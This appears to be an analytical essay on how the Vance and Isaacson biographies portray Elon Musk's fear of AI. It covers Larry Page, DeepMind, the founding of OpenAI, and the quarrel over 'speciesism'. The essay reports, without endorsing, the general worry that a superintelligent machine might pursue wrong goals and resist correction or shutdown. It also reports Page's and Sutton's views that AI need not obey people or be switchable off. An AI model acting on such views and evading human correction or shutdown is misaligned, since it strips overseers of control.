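# Elon Musk's fears about AI in the biographies by Ashlee Vance (2015) and Walter Isaacson (2023)

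## What did Vance's 2015 biography report about Musk and AI?

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the electric-car maker Tesla, has often warned in public since 2014 that artificial intelligence could end human life. Two biographies discuss this fear and its focus on Larry Page, who co-founded Google and was its chief executive when the first book came out. Ashlee Vance, a technology reporter at Bloomberg Businessweek, published *Elon Musk: Tesla, SpaceX, and the Quest for a Fantastic Future* on 19 May 2015. Walter Isaacson, who had already written biographies of Steve Jobs and Albert Einstein, published *Elon Musk* on 12 September 2023.

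Demis Hassabis, a video-game designer and AI researcher (Isaacson, 2023), co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of mental work that humans can. Musk invested in DeepMind, and Google bought it in January 2014. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, founded the AI laboratory OpenAI with Musk and others in December 2015, seven months after Vance's book came out.

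The fear concerns superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. People could find such a machine very hard to correct or switch off because it could out-plan them. Those who worry about this mostly imagine a machine that pursues the wrong goal extremely well, not one that hates anyone. Its makers might have given it a slightly wrong goal, or it might have picked up one nobody chose. Others expect engineers to find and fix such faults along the way, as they have with earlier machines.

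### How the two authors got their material

Vance worked for a year and a half without Musk's cooperation. He wrote a cover story on Musk in 2012, sold a book proposal and then made his case to Musk for an hour at Tesla's headquarters, as he told Sneha Abraham for *The Full Elon* (2016). Two days later Musk declined by email. Vance carried on and had interviewed about 200 people by the time Musk telephoned and offered to cooperate if he could read the book before publication and add footnotes where he thought it wrong. *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, an authorised excerpt from the first chapter, describes Vance refusing both conditions over dinner. He had prepared a forty-five-minute speech, but Musk stopped him after a couple of minutes and said "Okay."

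From then on, Vance and Musk met for dinner about once a month, for roughly 40 hours in all according to Vice's *The Odd Empathy of Elon Musk*. Musk also gave Vance access to his executives, friends and family. Musk received the book only after printing had started.

Isaacson had much closer access to Musk than Vance did. He followed Musk for about two years from 2021, sat in on meetings, and interviewed relatives, colleagues and adversaries. Musk did not see Isaacson's book before it was published either.

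Reviewers thought Isaacson was too close to Musk. Jennifer Szalai of The New York Times found him at times too patient with Musk, and the political scientist Dave Karpf, in *Elon Musk and the Infinite Rebuy*, complained that he kept to Musk's point of view even in scenes he had witnessed. The best evidence for this criticism is Isaacson's correction to his account of a Ukrainian drone attack near Crimea. He had written that Musk ordered engineers to cut off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, during the attack, but when Musk disputed this, Isaacson conceded that the coverage had already been off. Karpf points out that Isaacson had interviewed no Ukrainians. Isaacson has said that Musk never told him to leave anything out, though this addresses censorship more than closeness.

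Karpf also faults both biographers for accepting Musk's word about his early life. His example is Musk's University of Pennsylvania degree, which is dated 1997 although Musk left in 1995. Isaacson passes over the gap, while Vance asked about it and, in Karpf's view, let Musk persuade him. This is a little harsh on Vance, who reports in an appendix to *Elon Musk* that he confirmed the 1997 date with the university's registrar, questioned Stanford physics professors, and obtained from Musk a 2009 letter in which Stanford acknowledged admitting him in 1995. Vance does rely on Musk for the cause of the delay, a mix-up over history and English credits.

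Musk emailed Vance every couple of pages while reading the book and, Vance told Abraham, called it 95 percent accurate at the end. He complained only after the first press stories appeared. Geier (2015) reported in Fortune that Musk tweeted on 12 May 2015 that nobody independent had fact-checked the book and that readers should take it with a grain of salt. He was angry about an anonymous Tesla employee's claim that Musk had rebuked him by email for missing an event to attend his child's birth. Vance stood by the story when Vice asked, although he had never seen the email.

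In August 2017 Musk again commented on the book, calling it "mostly correct" but "rife with errors", according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says 2015 Biography ‘Mostly Correct,’ But Contests Assistant Firing Anecdote* (2017). This time he objected to the story of his long-time assistant Mary Beth Brown, who, in Vance's account, asked for an executive's pay and lost her job. According to International Business Times UK, Musk said that the work had become too much for one generalist, that Brown left with 52 weeks of salary and stock, and that Vance had never checked the story with him. But Vance's account includes Musk's explanation of why she left, so the two had evidently discussed it in some form.

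Both disputed stories are about how Musk treated his staff. He did not single out the AI passage in either round of complaints, although it is in the book's opening pages, where he could hardly have missed it. This modestly supports Vance's report of the conversation.

### The dinner

Musk brought up AI at the dinner where Vance won access to him, before they began bargaining over it. He said that Larry Page might already be building "a fleet of artificial-intelligence-enhanced robots" able to destroy mankind, and Vance describes this as the major fear keeping Musk up at night. Musk was not reassured by his close friendship with Page or by his belief that Page meant well. In Vance's account, Page's good nature was part of the problem, because it led him to assume that machines would always obey people.

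Very little of this is in Musk's own words. Vance quotes three sentences: "I'm really worried about this," "I'm not as optimistic," and "He could produce something evil by accident." The robots, the fleet and the diagnosis of Page's character are all Vance's paraphrase. Set out in steps, with one unstated link supplied, the argument runs like this:

1. Page is a decent man who wants AI to do people good.
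2. Because he is decent, he assumes that the machines he builds will go on obeying.
3. Someone who assumes obedience sees little reason to guard against disobedience, and so takes too little care. (Vance leaves this step for the reader to fill in.)
4. Powerful machines may in fact not obey.
5. Page could therefore cause a catastrophe that he never intended.

In Vance's account, Musk and Page both want people to be safe, but they disagree about how machines will behave. Musk's argument does not assume that anyone intends harm. The quarrel that Isaacson later described was different, because Page questioned whether humanity deserved special protection at all.

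The second step, from Page's good will to an assumption that machines will obey, is the weakest, because many kind people are pessimistic about machines. Vance cites no precaution that Page skipped and no remark that shows Page making this assumption. Vance repeated the diagnosis in an interview for Business Insider's *Elon Musk is terrified that Google CEO Larry Page will accidentally create ...*, saying that Musk thought Page was good at heart but "naive" in expecting things to go right. The same article cites a 2014 Financial Times interview in which Page expected computers to take over most jobs and thought people should embrace the change. That optimism is about employment, so it doesn't show what Page thought about machines that stop obeying.

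The real disagreement is over the fourth step, and Vance records no reasons that Musk gave for it at the dinner. If the step is right, good intentions would protect neither Page nor anyone else who builds such machines, including Musk, who within two years of the conversation was helping to found an AI laboratory of his own.

So the scene is good evidence of what Musk was saying about Page, but much poorer evidence of what Page believed or what Google was making. Karpf's objection that Musk's biographers take his word for things applies to using the scene as evidence about Page and Google. Vance heard Musk's side at that table and presents it as such.

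A second version of the scene, which has caused some confusion, appears in a publisher's sample of Vance's *Elon Musk and the Quest for a Fantastic Future*, a separate book with a shorter subtitle than the original. The text is simpler, has 17 chapters instead of 11, leaves out the gin and tonic, and mentions the 2016 merger of Tesla and SolarCity. The sample doesn't identify the edition, but it is almost certainly the one for young readers. In it Musk "confessed to being terrified", while in the original a fear keeps him up at night. The "artificial intelligence doom-and-gloom talk" of 2015 becomes thoughts of robots taking over humanity. Musk's three quoted sentences are identical in both versions, so they are the most reliable guide to what he said. For the rest, the 2015 wording is the better source to quote.

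### When the dinner took place, and why robots

Vance does not date his first dinner with Musk, but it probably took place between late 2013 and the middle of 2014. It came eighteen months after he told Musk that he planned to write a book. That plan grew out of the 2012 cover story, which Vance undertook after SpaceX had flown a capsule to the International Space Station in May of that year and Tesla had delivered its Model S sedan in June. The dinner therefore took place at the end of 2013 at the earliest. Vance's last dinner with Musk came several months after the first, and Musk was still talking then about children he might have with his wife, Talulah Riley. By early 2015, Musk had announced their divorce.

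One detail may conflict with Vance's "eighteen months" of monthly dinners. He writes that Musk told him about the Hyperloop, a plan for passenger pods in low-pressure tubes, in an interview before mentioning it to anyone outside his inner circle. Musk unveiled the Hyperloop in August 2013, so the interview took place before then. It may have been an interview for the magazine story, which would not affect the dating of the dinners. But if it took place at one of the dinners, they began earlier and Vance's figure is imprecise.

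During 2013 Google acquired a string of robotics firms, including Boston Dynamics, known for machines that walk and run. Musk was probably speaking that winter or the following spring, so he had an obvious reason to picture robots. Reed made this connection in *Elon Musk fears Google will build ‘a fleet of robots’* (May 2015), citing the purchases of Boston Dynamics and Meka as grounds for taking Musk seriously. Vance writes in his last chapter that Google "has acquired dozens of robotics companies" as it tries to merge code and machine, but the passage is about smartphones and thermostats, and he does not tie the purchases to Musk's fear.

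The purchases are only a plausible explanation. Musk may have been drawing on science fiction. Vance told Business Insider that Musk had always followed AI because he was "totally into sci-fi", and that Musk had been investing in AI start-ups to keep an eye on them. Or the fleet may be Vance's own image for something Musk described more abstractly. Google also bought DeepMind in the same period, in January 2014, which would have given Musk a different reason for alarm, related to software. The dinner scene does not mention DeepMind or show whether the two men were talking before or after that sale.

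In the epilogue, Vance places the danger in Google's computers rather than in robots. He opens with a list of things that might have happened by the time people read the book, including Musk declaring war on the AI "coming to life inside of Google's data centers". This is more or less a joke, since the next line is "Who knows?", but it is closer to the way people now discuss superintelligence than a marching army is. Vance also mentions AI in the last chapter, where he summarises the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that it will eliminate many of today's common jobs, but that passage is unrelated to Musk's fear.

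### Page's side of the friendship

Page also spoke warmly about Musk to Vance, who calls Page one of Musk's best friends and most ardent admirers. Musk had no home in Silicon Valley and stayed with friends when he worked there. "He's kind of homeless, which I think is sort of funny," Page said, explaining that Musk would email to ask whether he could come over that night. Page had not yet given him a key. The two also met with Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, at a private apartment Google kept in Palo Alto. The investor George Zachary was there once when they discussed an electric jet that could take off vertically and dock at a port in Manhattan. Page described such talk to Vance as "kind of our recreation".

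Page admired Musk's choice of problems: cars, global warming, and settling other planets. He told Vance he felt misquoted by an earlier report that he would leave Musk all his money, but he stood by the sentiment, because Musk made a good case for a second home for humanity: "otherwise we might all die". Page therefore appears in the book as someone who thinks human extinction is worth spending money to prevent, which fits the well-meaning friend of the dinner scene. His remarks, which come in the last chapter, do not mention AI, and Vance does not report asking him about the fear Musk expressed in the first.

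Later writers have interpreted the sleepovers differently, drawing on information that was not public in May 2015. Fortune (2023) paired Page's line about the key with Isaacson's report that Musk and Page no longer speak. In a 2025 deposition for his lawsuit against Altman, Musk traced his fear of Google's dominance to a conversation with Page while staying at Page's house, according to Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026).

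### What the press made of it

The first stories about Vance's book were about topics other than AI. On 11 May, The Washington Post ran a list of the book's best quotations. Geier's *Here are some insane quotes about Elon Musk* (2015), published in Fortune the same day, included Page's remark that Musk was "kind of homeless" and the email about the childbirth. The childbirth story and Musk's denial of it got much of the early attention.

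Articles about Musk's fear of Page followed over the next two weeks: Reed's on 16 May, Business Insider's on 24 May, and BetaNews' *Elon Musk is afraid Larry Page might end up destroying the world* (2015) on 26 May. All three relied on the same few sentences from the book. By 3 June, websites had borrowed enough from the book as a whole that Roberts, in *How much is too much?* (2015), asked whether those reprinting long excerpts were infringing Vance's copyright.

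Websites changed Vance's wording as they repeated it. Vance had written that Page "might well have been building" the robots, which suggests work already under way, but Reed's article said that Page and Google could build them. Reed's headline also put the description of the fleet in quotation marks after Musk's name, so a reader would take Vance's paraphrase for Musk's own words. The sites were more faithful to the idea that the harm would be accidental, which is central to the argument. Reed, BetaNews and Business Insider all mentioned Page's good intentions or Musk's friendship with him, even under headlines about the end of the world.

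Musk's general view of AI was already public before Vance's biography came out in 2015. Metz (2018) recalls in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that Musk called the technology "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in 2014. In October of that year, Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we're summoning the demon". Vance added that Musk was worried about a specific person, a close friend who ran one of the richest companies in the world.

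Some people doubted that Musk's warnings about AI were sincere. Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over*, a summary of a 2017 Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd, reports that critics called Musk a "drama queen" and took the warnings for brand-building. Vance told Dowd that he thought Musk was sincere. He had said much the same to Vice in May 2015, in an interview with little about AI and nothing about Page. He said the thought of the human species being wiped out was "all consuming" for Musk, who in his view felt more for mankind than for the individuals around him. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a long 2023 review of the biography, also accepts that Musk is serious about the danger and credits him with backing research on keeping AI under control before it was fashionable, but the reviewer thinks his plans for doing so are bad.

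## What did Isaacson add about the years 2012 to 2015, and which of it was new?

Vance reported that Musk feared what Page might build, but not how he came to fear it. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) traces the fear from a conversation in 2012 to the founding of OpenAI. Time published this adaptation from Isaacson's book six days before the book went on sale.

### The talk in the SpaceX canteen

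Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory. In the canteen, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness in the event of a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to the list, because machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right.

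Isaacson's source is evidently Hassabis, whom he quotes on quickly hitting it off with Musk. Musk may have confirmed the story, since Isaacson also reports what Musk concluded from the talk, but Isaacson doesn't quote him on it.

Maureen Dowd had already described the conversation in Vanity Fair in March 2017. In her version, Musk already sees Mars as a place to flee to if AI turned on humanity, and Newser's summary of the article uses the word "bolt-hole" for this. The New York Times published a third version three months after Isaacson's book. In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) agree with Isaacson that Hassabis raised the danger and that Musk was lost for words. They interviewed more than 80 people for the article and quote Hassabis elsewhere in it, so he is probably the source for both 2023 versions, and they shouldn't count as two independent accounts.

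The two versions imply different sources for Musk's fear. In Dowd's, he was already worried about AI when he sat down with Hassabis, perhaps because of the science fiction that Vance thought had always drawn him to the subject. Isaacson's version implies that he got the worry from Hassabis, who was himself trying to build AGI.

The New York Times version is more compatible with Dowd's than it first appears. In it, Hassabis says that the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. The "particular danger" that Musk had not considered could therefore be that AI would follow people to Mars, and not AI in general. If Musk had been counting on Mars as a refuge, that could explain why he fell silent. Isaacson's version, in which AI was missing from Musk's list, is the hardest to reconcile with Dowd's.

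Hassabis more likely strengthened a worry Musk already had than gave him a new one, though the evidence is thin. All three versions appeared years after the event, and each makes one of the two men look good. In one, Musk foresaw the danger, and in the other two, Hassabis warned him of it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge noted that Musk had also tweeted about *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. But the book came out in 2014, after Musk had invested in DeepMind, so it could only have strengthened an existing fear.

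The 2023 versions also show that DeepMind's co-founder understood the danger. According to Metz and colleagues, the company's founders believed that knowing the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Musk's complaint was about who would own the company, and he could hardly have claimed that nobody at DeepMind had thought about the risks.

### The investment in DeepMind

Isaacson writes that Musk promptly put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor its work. Musk had given this reason on CNBC in June 2014, eleven months before Vance's book came out. Weiss's Entrepreneur article *Elon Musk: I'm Afraid of a 'Terminator'-Like Catastrophe* (2014) reported that Musk was not looking for a return from DeepMind or from Vicarious, another AI company he had backed, but liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on". Fortune (2017) quotes him from the same interview on the *Terminator*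 films and the "scary outcomes" that people should try to avoid. So the motive had been public for nine years when Isaacson's book appeared, although the sum may have been new.

Metz and colleagues report that Musk had an informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run but broke it for DeepMind, which supports his stated motive for investing. His minority stake let him watch the company but not control it. When Google bought DeepMind, he made money but was no longer an investor in the company.

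Musk may have helped bring about Google's purchase of DeepMind. In Isaacson's account, he described the company to Page a few weeks after the canteen talk. LessWrong's *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, adds that Musk bragged to Page about his investment and that this possibly prompted Google to buy DeepMind. Metz and colleagues give a different reason for Page's interest, a demonstration of DeepMind's system playing old Atari video games. Both may have played a part. If Musk's talk contributed, his effort to keep watch on DeepMind helped Page acquire it, though Page was the man he least trusted with it.

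### The attempt to stop Google

Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind. According to Isaacson, he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they went into an upstairs closet and spoke to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Google still announced the purchase in January 2014.

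Isaacson does not say who described the call to him. It could have been Musk, Nosek or Hassabis, who all took part, but Isaacson quotes only Musk.

The Wall Street Journal had reported the bid four months before the book. In *Elon Musk Tries to Direct AI—Again*, Jin (2023) cited people familiar with the talks who said that Musk's interest was informal and never reached DeepMind's board. Jin presented this as previously unreported. The article also said Musk had told associates that Page couldn't be trusted to oversee advanced AI, which is essentially what he says in Isaacson's account of the closet call. When the Time adaptation appeared, Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023) noted that others had already documented the attempt. Isaacson's additions appear to be Nosek's part in it, the closet call and Musk's direct words to Hassabis. Mallaby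 dates the bid to early 2014, but the acquisition was announced that January, so his date may differ from Isaacson's by only a few weeks.

The accounts differ more on what Musk wanted. Isaacson describes an effort to keep DeepMind out of Page's hands, while Jin describes an attempt to buy the company and steer its research. Mallaby, as quoted in the LessWrong review, is harsher, saying that a year later Musk was bitter and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor who had met Musk, told Jin that Musk believed people can't be relied on to control technology and that it should advance according to his own vision. These motives are compatible, since anyone who thought Page was a danger would want someone else in charge, and Musk seems to have had himself in mind. His reported words to Hassabis were also only about Page, and he made his general objection to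 corporate control later.

According to the LessWrong review, DeepMind's Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, while Musk's ability to raise the money looked doubtful without the investor Peter Thiel. Metz and colleagues report that the founders also demanded a ban on military uses and independent oversight of any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused those terms. So the founders took the danger seriously and chose Google partly for safety reasons. Isaacson's Time account gives none of these reasons, which rather supports Karpf's complaint that Isaacson stays with Musk's point of view.

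The episode also changes how Vance's dinner scene reads. Given the dinner's likely date, Musk was either still trying to keep DeepMind from Page or had recently failed, which Vance may not have known. Musk's alarm therefore had a more definite cause than an imagined fleet of robots. But he was also talking about his rival for a company he wanted, and Vance's readers couldn't have known this.

### The meeting with Obama

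Isaacson writes that Musk then held dinner discussions about AI safety and ways to counter Google, and approached President Obama, who agreed to meet him alone in May 2015. Musk explained the risk and suggested regulation. He told Isaacson that "Obama got it," but he came away thinking the president would not act. Vance's book came out the same month, too early to include the meeting.

Musk is the only source for what he and Obama discussed, and Isaacson doesn't quote Obama or an aide. Musk told the story again under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports him saying that he "really just wanted to warn him about AI". The oath makes Musk more accountable for the story but doesn't corroborate it. OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting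 was about AI safety, though Savitt's job was to raise doubts and his question is not evidence.

Isaacson's account of the meeting has some indirect support. In the October 2014 talk in which he compared AI to summoning a demon, Musk also said he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be regulatory oversight, perhaps international, according to remarks reproduced by CSER. It would have been natural for him to ask the president for regulation seven months later. Musk also testified that he used to talk about AI safety to "anyone and everyone", and that his brother called it a "buzzkill". Isaacson may not have been the first to report the meeting.

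Isaacson's order of events is harder to accept. He presents the dinners and the approach to Obama as Musk's response to a disappointing first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. Metz and colleagues date that meeting to 14 August 2015, three months after Musk saw Obama. If they are right, the meeting cannot have prompted Musk to go to Obama.

### OpenAI and the case for openness

Isaacson writes that Musk and Altman decided at a small dinner in Palo Alto to start a nonprofit laboratory that would give its software away. Metz and colleagues also describe a dinner that several researchers attended, a few weeks after a party in July 2015. Musk told Isaacson that the founders wanted "something like a Linux version of AI", which no single person or company would control. Linux is a free operating system whose code anyone may read, change and run.

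In Isaacson's account, the diners discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They chose many, because systems of similar strength could contain one that went wrong or had a reckless owner, whereas nobody could stop a system far more powerful than the rest. Publishing the code was meant to produce that balance. Musk also wanted each system to act as an extension of some person's will, so that it would not develop goals of its own. This later became one of the reasons for Neuralink, his brain-implant company.

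The founders had said nearly all of this in public when they launched OpenAI. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted a statement on OpenAI's website that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as widely distributed "as is possible safely". Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that there were two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a small number, and "We think probably many is good." The dinner question in Isaacson's book is very close to what Musk told Levy, so either Musk remembered the evening well or he had been giving the same answer for eight years.

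Page's part in the decision also became public before the book, but only a few months earlier. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, recalls that Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that OpenAI existed because of his late-night talks with Page, and that Page had not seemed to take safety seriously enough. In May Musk told CNBC that the founders had asked what the opposite of Google would be and had settled on an open-source nonprofit.

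The comparison with Linux is not very reassuring. Someone who misuses Linux can do damage, but no copy of it can escape its owner's control and out-plan everyone else. Free code also doesn't supply the computers to run it on. In correspondence that OpenAI later published, Ilya Sutskever, a researcher it had hired from Google, wrote in July 2017 that the lab's hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year. He believed that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, but most users of free software couldn't afford even a small part of that.

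At the launch, Levy asked whether OpenAI wouldn't be empowering him if he were "Dr. Evil". Musk called it an excellent question and said they had debated it quite a bit. Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single overwhelming AI would be worse, because nothing could oppose it if it went wrong or fell into Dr. Evil's hands.

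Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, thought that Levy and the founders were worrying about evil people when they should have worried about careless ones. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) describes two builders. "Dr. Good" spends years testing a system before switching it on, while "Dr. Amoral" skips the tests and so wins any fair race. Alexander's best hope is that the most capable researchers side with Dr. Good and get well ahead. But if she publishes her work as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it while she is still testing. Openness then lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how soon the system is switched on.

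Alexander acknowledges that this depends on two assumptions. One is that AI could go from well below human ability to far above it within weeks, leaving no time for a balance among many systems to form. The other is that such a machine would be very hard to control, so it would matter little who owned it. He grants that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense if AI instead improves slowly and stays manageable. Even then he expects little benefit from it, because competitors eventually wore down Microsoft's dominance and governments can break up monopolies. He would prefer constitutional government to Google taking over the world with a superintelligent machine that obeys Page, but he doesn't consider such a takeover nearly as bad as human extinction. Musk was trying to keep AI away from Page, while Alexander thought people would be lucky if anyone could control such a machine.

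Altman's reply to Levy does not answer this, because he was talking about people who mean harm and assumed that well-behaved systems would arrive in time, match the bad ones in strength and do what their owners want. The word "safely" on OpenAI's website left some room to hold back dangerous work, but Altman also told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Alexander himself suggested a kinder defence, that OpenAI might be a desperate gamble to get some safety research done in time. People in the field had given him the impression that careless teams were already racing ahead.

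Hassabis objected to a rival laboratory, open or not. According to the LessWrong review, he hoped to gather the best researchers into one team, something like the Manhattan Project, and he was angry that Musk had listened to DeepMind's plans before helping to start a competitor. In April 2023 Musk told Carlson that OpenAI had turned a "unipolar world", in which DeepMind had about three-quarters of all AI talent, into a bipolar one. The founders had wanted many leading laboratories, not two, and two rivals have every reason to hurry. The founders had also treated competing with Google and publishing the results as one proposal, though a laboratory can compete without publishing. Alexander objects mainly to the publishing.

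Musk was still worried about DeepMind after OpenAI's launch. In a private email of 19 February 2016, also in the correspondence that OpenAI released, he told Sutskever, Altman and their co-founder Greg Brockman that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind increases every year".

### What was new

| Episode | In Vance (2015)? | Public before Isaacson's book? | Apparently first in Isaacson |
|---|---|---|---|
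| Canteen talk with Hassabis, 2012 | No | Yes, in Dowd's different version (2017) | Hassabis raises the danger and Musk falls silent |
| Investment in DeepMind | Not in the dinner scene | Yes, from Musk himself on CNBC (June 2014) | Perhaps the sum of $5 million |
| Attempt to stop Google's purchase | No | Yes, in Jin (May 2023) | Nosek's role, the closet call and Musk's words to Hassabis |
| Meeting with Obama, May 2015 | No; it took place the month the book came out | Uncertain | Uncertain |
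| Dinners that led to OpenAI | No; they came after the book | Yes for the reasoning (December 2015) and for Page's part in it (spring 2023) | Perhaps the comparison with Linux |

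## When did Musk and Page fall out, and could Vance have known?

Vance described Musk and Page as very close friends who disagreed about machines. Isaacson describes a bitter quarrel between them at Musk's birthday party in California's Napa Valley, where Page accused Musk of favouring his own species. Isaacson dates the party to 2013, probably before Vance's first dinner with Musk. Other accounts date it to July 2015, two months after Vance's book came out.

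### The argument at the party

In Isaacson's version, Musk argued that without safeguards AI might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe that people shouldn't let go out. Page thought this was sentimental nonsense and asked why a machine's consciousness, if it could have one, would be worth less. He called Musk a "specist" (usually spelled "speciesist"), and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

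The insult was public before Isaacson's book came out. Musk had told the story on Fox News five months earlier, and Spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it* (2023) thanked him for it. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who was at the party, had already described the exchange in *Life 3.0* (2017). Isaacson seems to have added Musk's side of it (the flicker of light and the "pro-human" reply).

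Tegmark gives the fullest account of Page's view, which he calls digital utopianism. Page held that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people don't try to stop or enslave digital minds. He wanted life to spread through the galaxy and thought it could only do so in digital form. He mainly worried that paranoia about AI would delay this, or that the military would take over the technology. Musk kept asking him for details, such as why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about.

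Tegmark was closer to Musk's side. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which promotes research on AI safety, and Musk had attended its conference that January. Tegmark nonetheless presents Page's case with respect and remembers Page as outnumbered.

Metz and colleagues add that Page, who has a vocal cord ailment, made his case in a whisper beside a fire pit while guests gathered to listen. He predicted that humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case humanity was doomed. Many guests were startled but amused, and took it for another of Silicon Valley's esoteric debates.

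Page does not appear to have given his own account of the argument in public. His side of it comes from Musk, Tegmark and the guests who spoke to The New York Times.

### Who had the better case?

Page argued that a mind's material doesn't matter morally, so a conscious machine would count for as much as a person. "Speciesist" comes from the debate about animals, where it describes people who discount an animal's suffering merely because the animal isn't human. Page also predicted that free digital minds will almost certainly turn out well, which is the part Musk questioned in Tegmark's account.

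The moral claim doesn't support the prediction. If a conscious machine matters as much as a person, that would be a good reason not to enslave it, but no reason to let it kill anyone, just as two people's equal worth doesn't entitle one to kill the other. Page would also have to show that people would come to no harm, or that their successors would be so much better that the loss was worth it. His remark about competition suggests the second, but the intelligence that is best at winning resources need not be best in any other way.

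Musk's replies have gaps too. When he says "I am pro-human", he admits the bias but doesn't defend it. His flicker of light argument is better, but it supports preserving consciousness, which a conscious machine could do without any humans. The argument helps him only if machines might not be conscious. Tegmark had raised this possibility with Page over dinner that evening, and Page called the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious a red herring. That is hard to reconcile with Isaacson's version, in which Page's argument depends on machines being conscious, because otherwise nobody would be left to enjoy the digital utopia.

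Other people in the field hold views like Page's, so Musk did not need to invent them. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a summary of a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off. Sutton sees nothing "sacred about human DNA" and could accept humanity's end if people were holding the universe back. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the essay's author that the few people who believe this are very influential.

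### 2013 or 2015?

| Event | Isaacson | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday quarrel | 2013 | 18 July 2015 (Tegmark); July 2015 (Metz and colleagues) |
| First meeting of DeepMind's ethics board | Before Musk met Obama in May 2015 | 14 August 2015 (Metz and colleagues) |
| Dinner that led to OpenAI | After the Obama meeting | A few weeks after the party (Metz and colleagues) |
| End of the friendship | After Musk recruited Sutskever | Soon after the party (Metz and colleagues) |

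Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species over digital life* (2023) noted the conflicting dates for the party but did not try to resolve them. The later date is much better supported. Tegmark was there, names the day, and published his account six years before Isaacson's book, before anyone disputed the year. Metz and colleagues agree with him, and their sources included two guests. But one of those guests could be Tegmark, and their article uses his unusual spelling, "specieist", so the accounts may not be independent. Isaacson gives no source for 2013 in his Time account. He may have relied on Musk's memory of a party several years earlier.

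The later date is consistent with Musk's marriage to Talulah Riley, although he had announced their divorce by early 2015. Tegmark says Musk gave the party with Riley, his "then wife", and Metz and colleagues say the marriage ended about a year later.

Vance's dinner scene also gives some support to the 2015 date. At the dinner, Musk complained that Page assumed machines would always obey people. At the party, Page argued that people shouldn't make them obey, which is a different and more alarming position. If Musk had already heard it in 2013, he would probably have mentioned it when he told Vance that Page might destroy mankind by accident. This is only suggestive, because Vance paraphrased Musk's complaint and Musk may have been discreet with a reporter he hardly knew.

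If the party took place in 2015, the quarrel cannot explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Isaacson describes the party and then writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" by the planned purchase, but Google announced the deal eighteen months before the date Tegmark gives. Isaacson also writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house, and that Page dismissed them. Those talks could have been enough to make Musk distrust Page by the end of 2013. Metz and colleagues report that Musk was angry about losing DeepMind, and that anger may have made the later quarrel worse.

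Vance could not have known about the quarrel, because it took place after his book was published. On 28 July 2015, ten days after the party, he was still giving talks about the book, including Commonwealth Club's *Ashlee Vance on Elon Musk, Tesla, Space-X and the Future* (2015).

Even if Isaacson's date is right, the friendship outlasted the argument that Vance missed. Thier recalls that in 2014 Page told Charlie Rose he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. In July 2015 Page was also a guest at a party that Metz and colleagues describe as for family and friends only. "Very close friends" was therefore a fair description in May 2015, whichever date is right. In 2016 Fortune still listed the two among business leaders "you didn't know were BFFs," so news of the break evidently spread slowly.

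Musk and Page almost certainly quarreled more than once. Musk told CNBC in 2023 that he had constantly urged Page to be careful, and Tegmark writes that Page made the accusation "at times" during the night, so Page may have used the word often and could have used it in 2013 as well. But it would be a considerable coincidence if they had the same argument, with the same insult, at two birthday parties in Napa. More likely, Isaacson or his source got the year wrong.

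### DeepMind's ethics board

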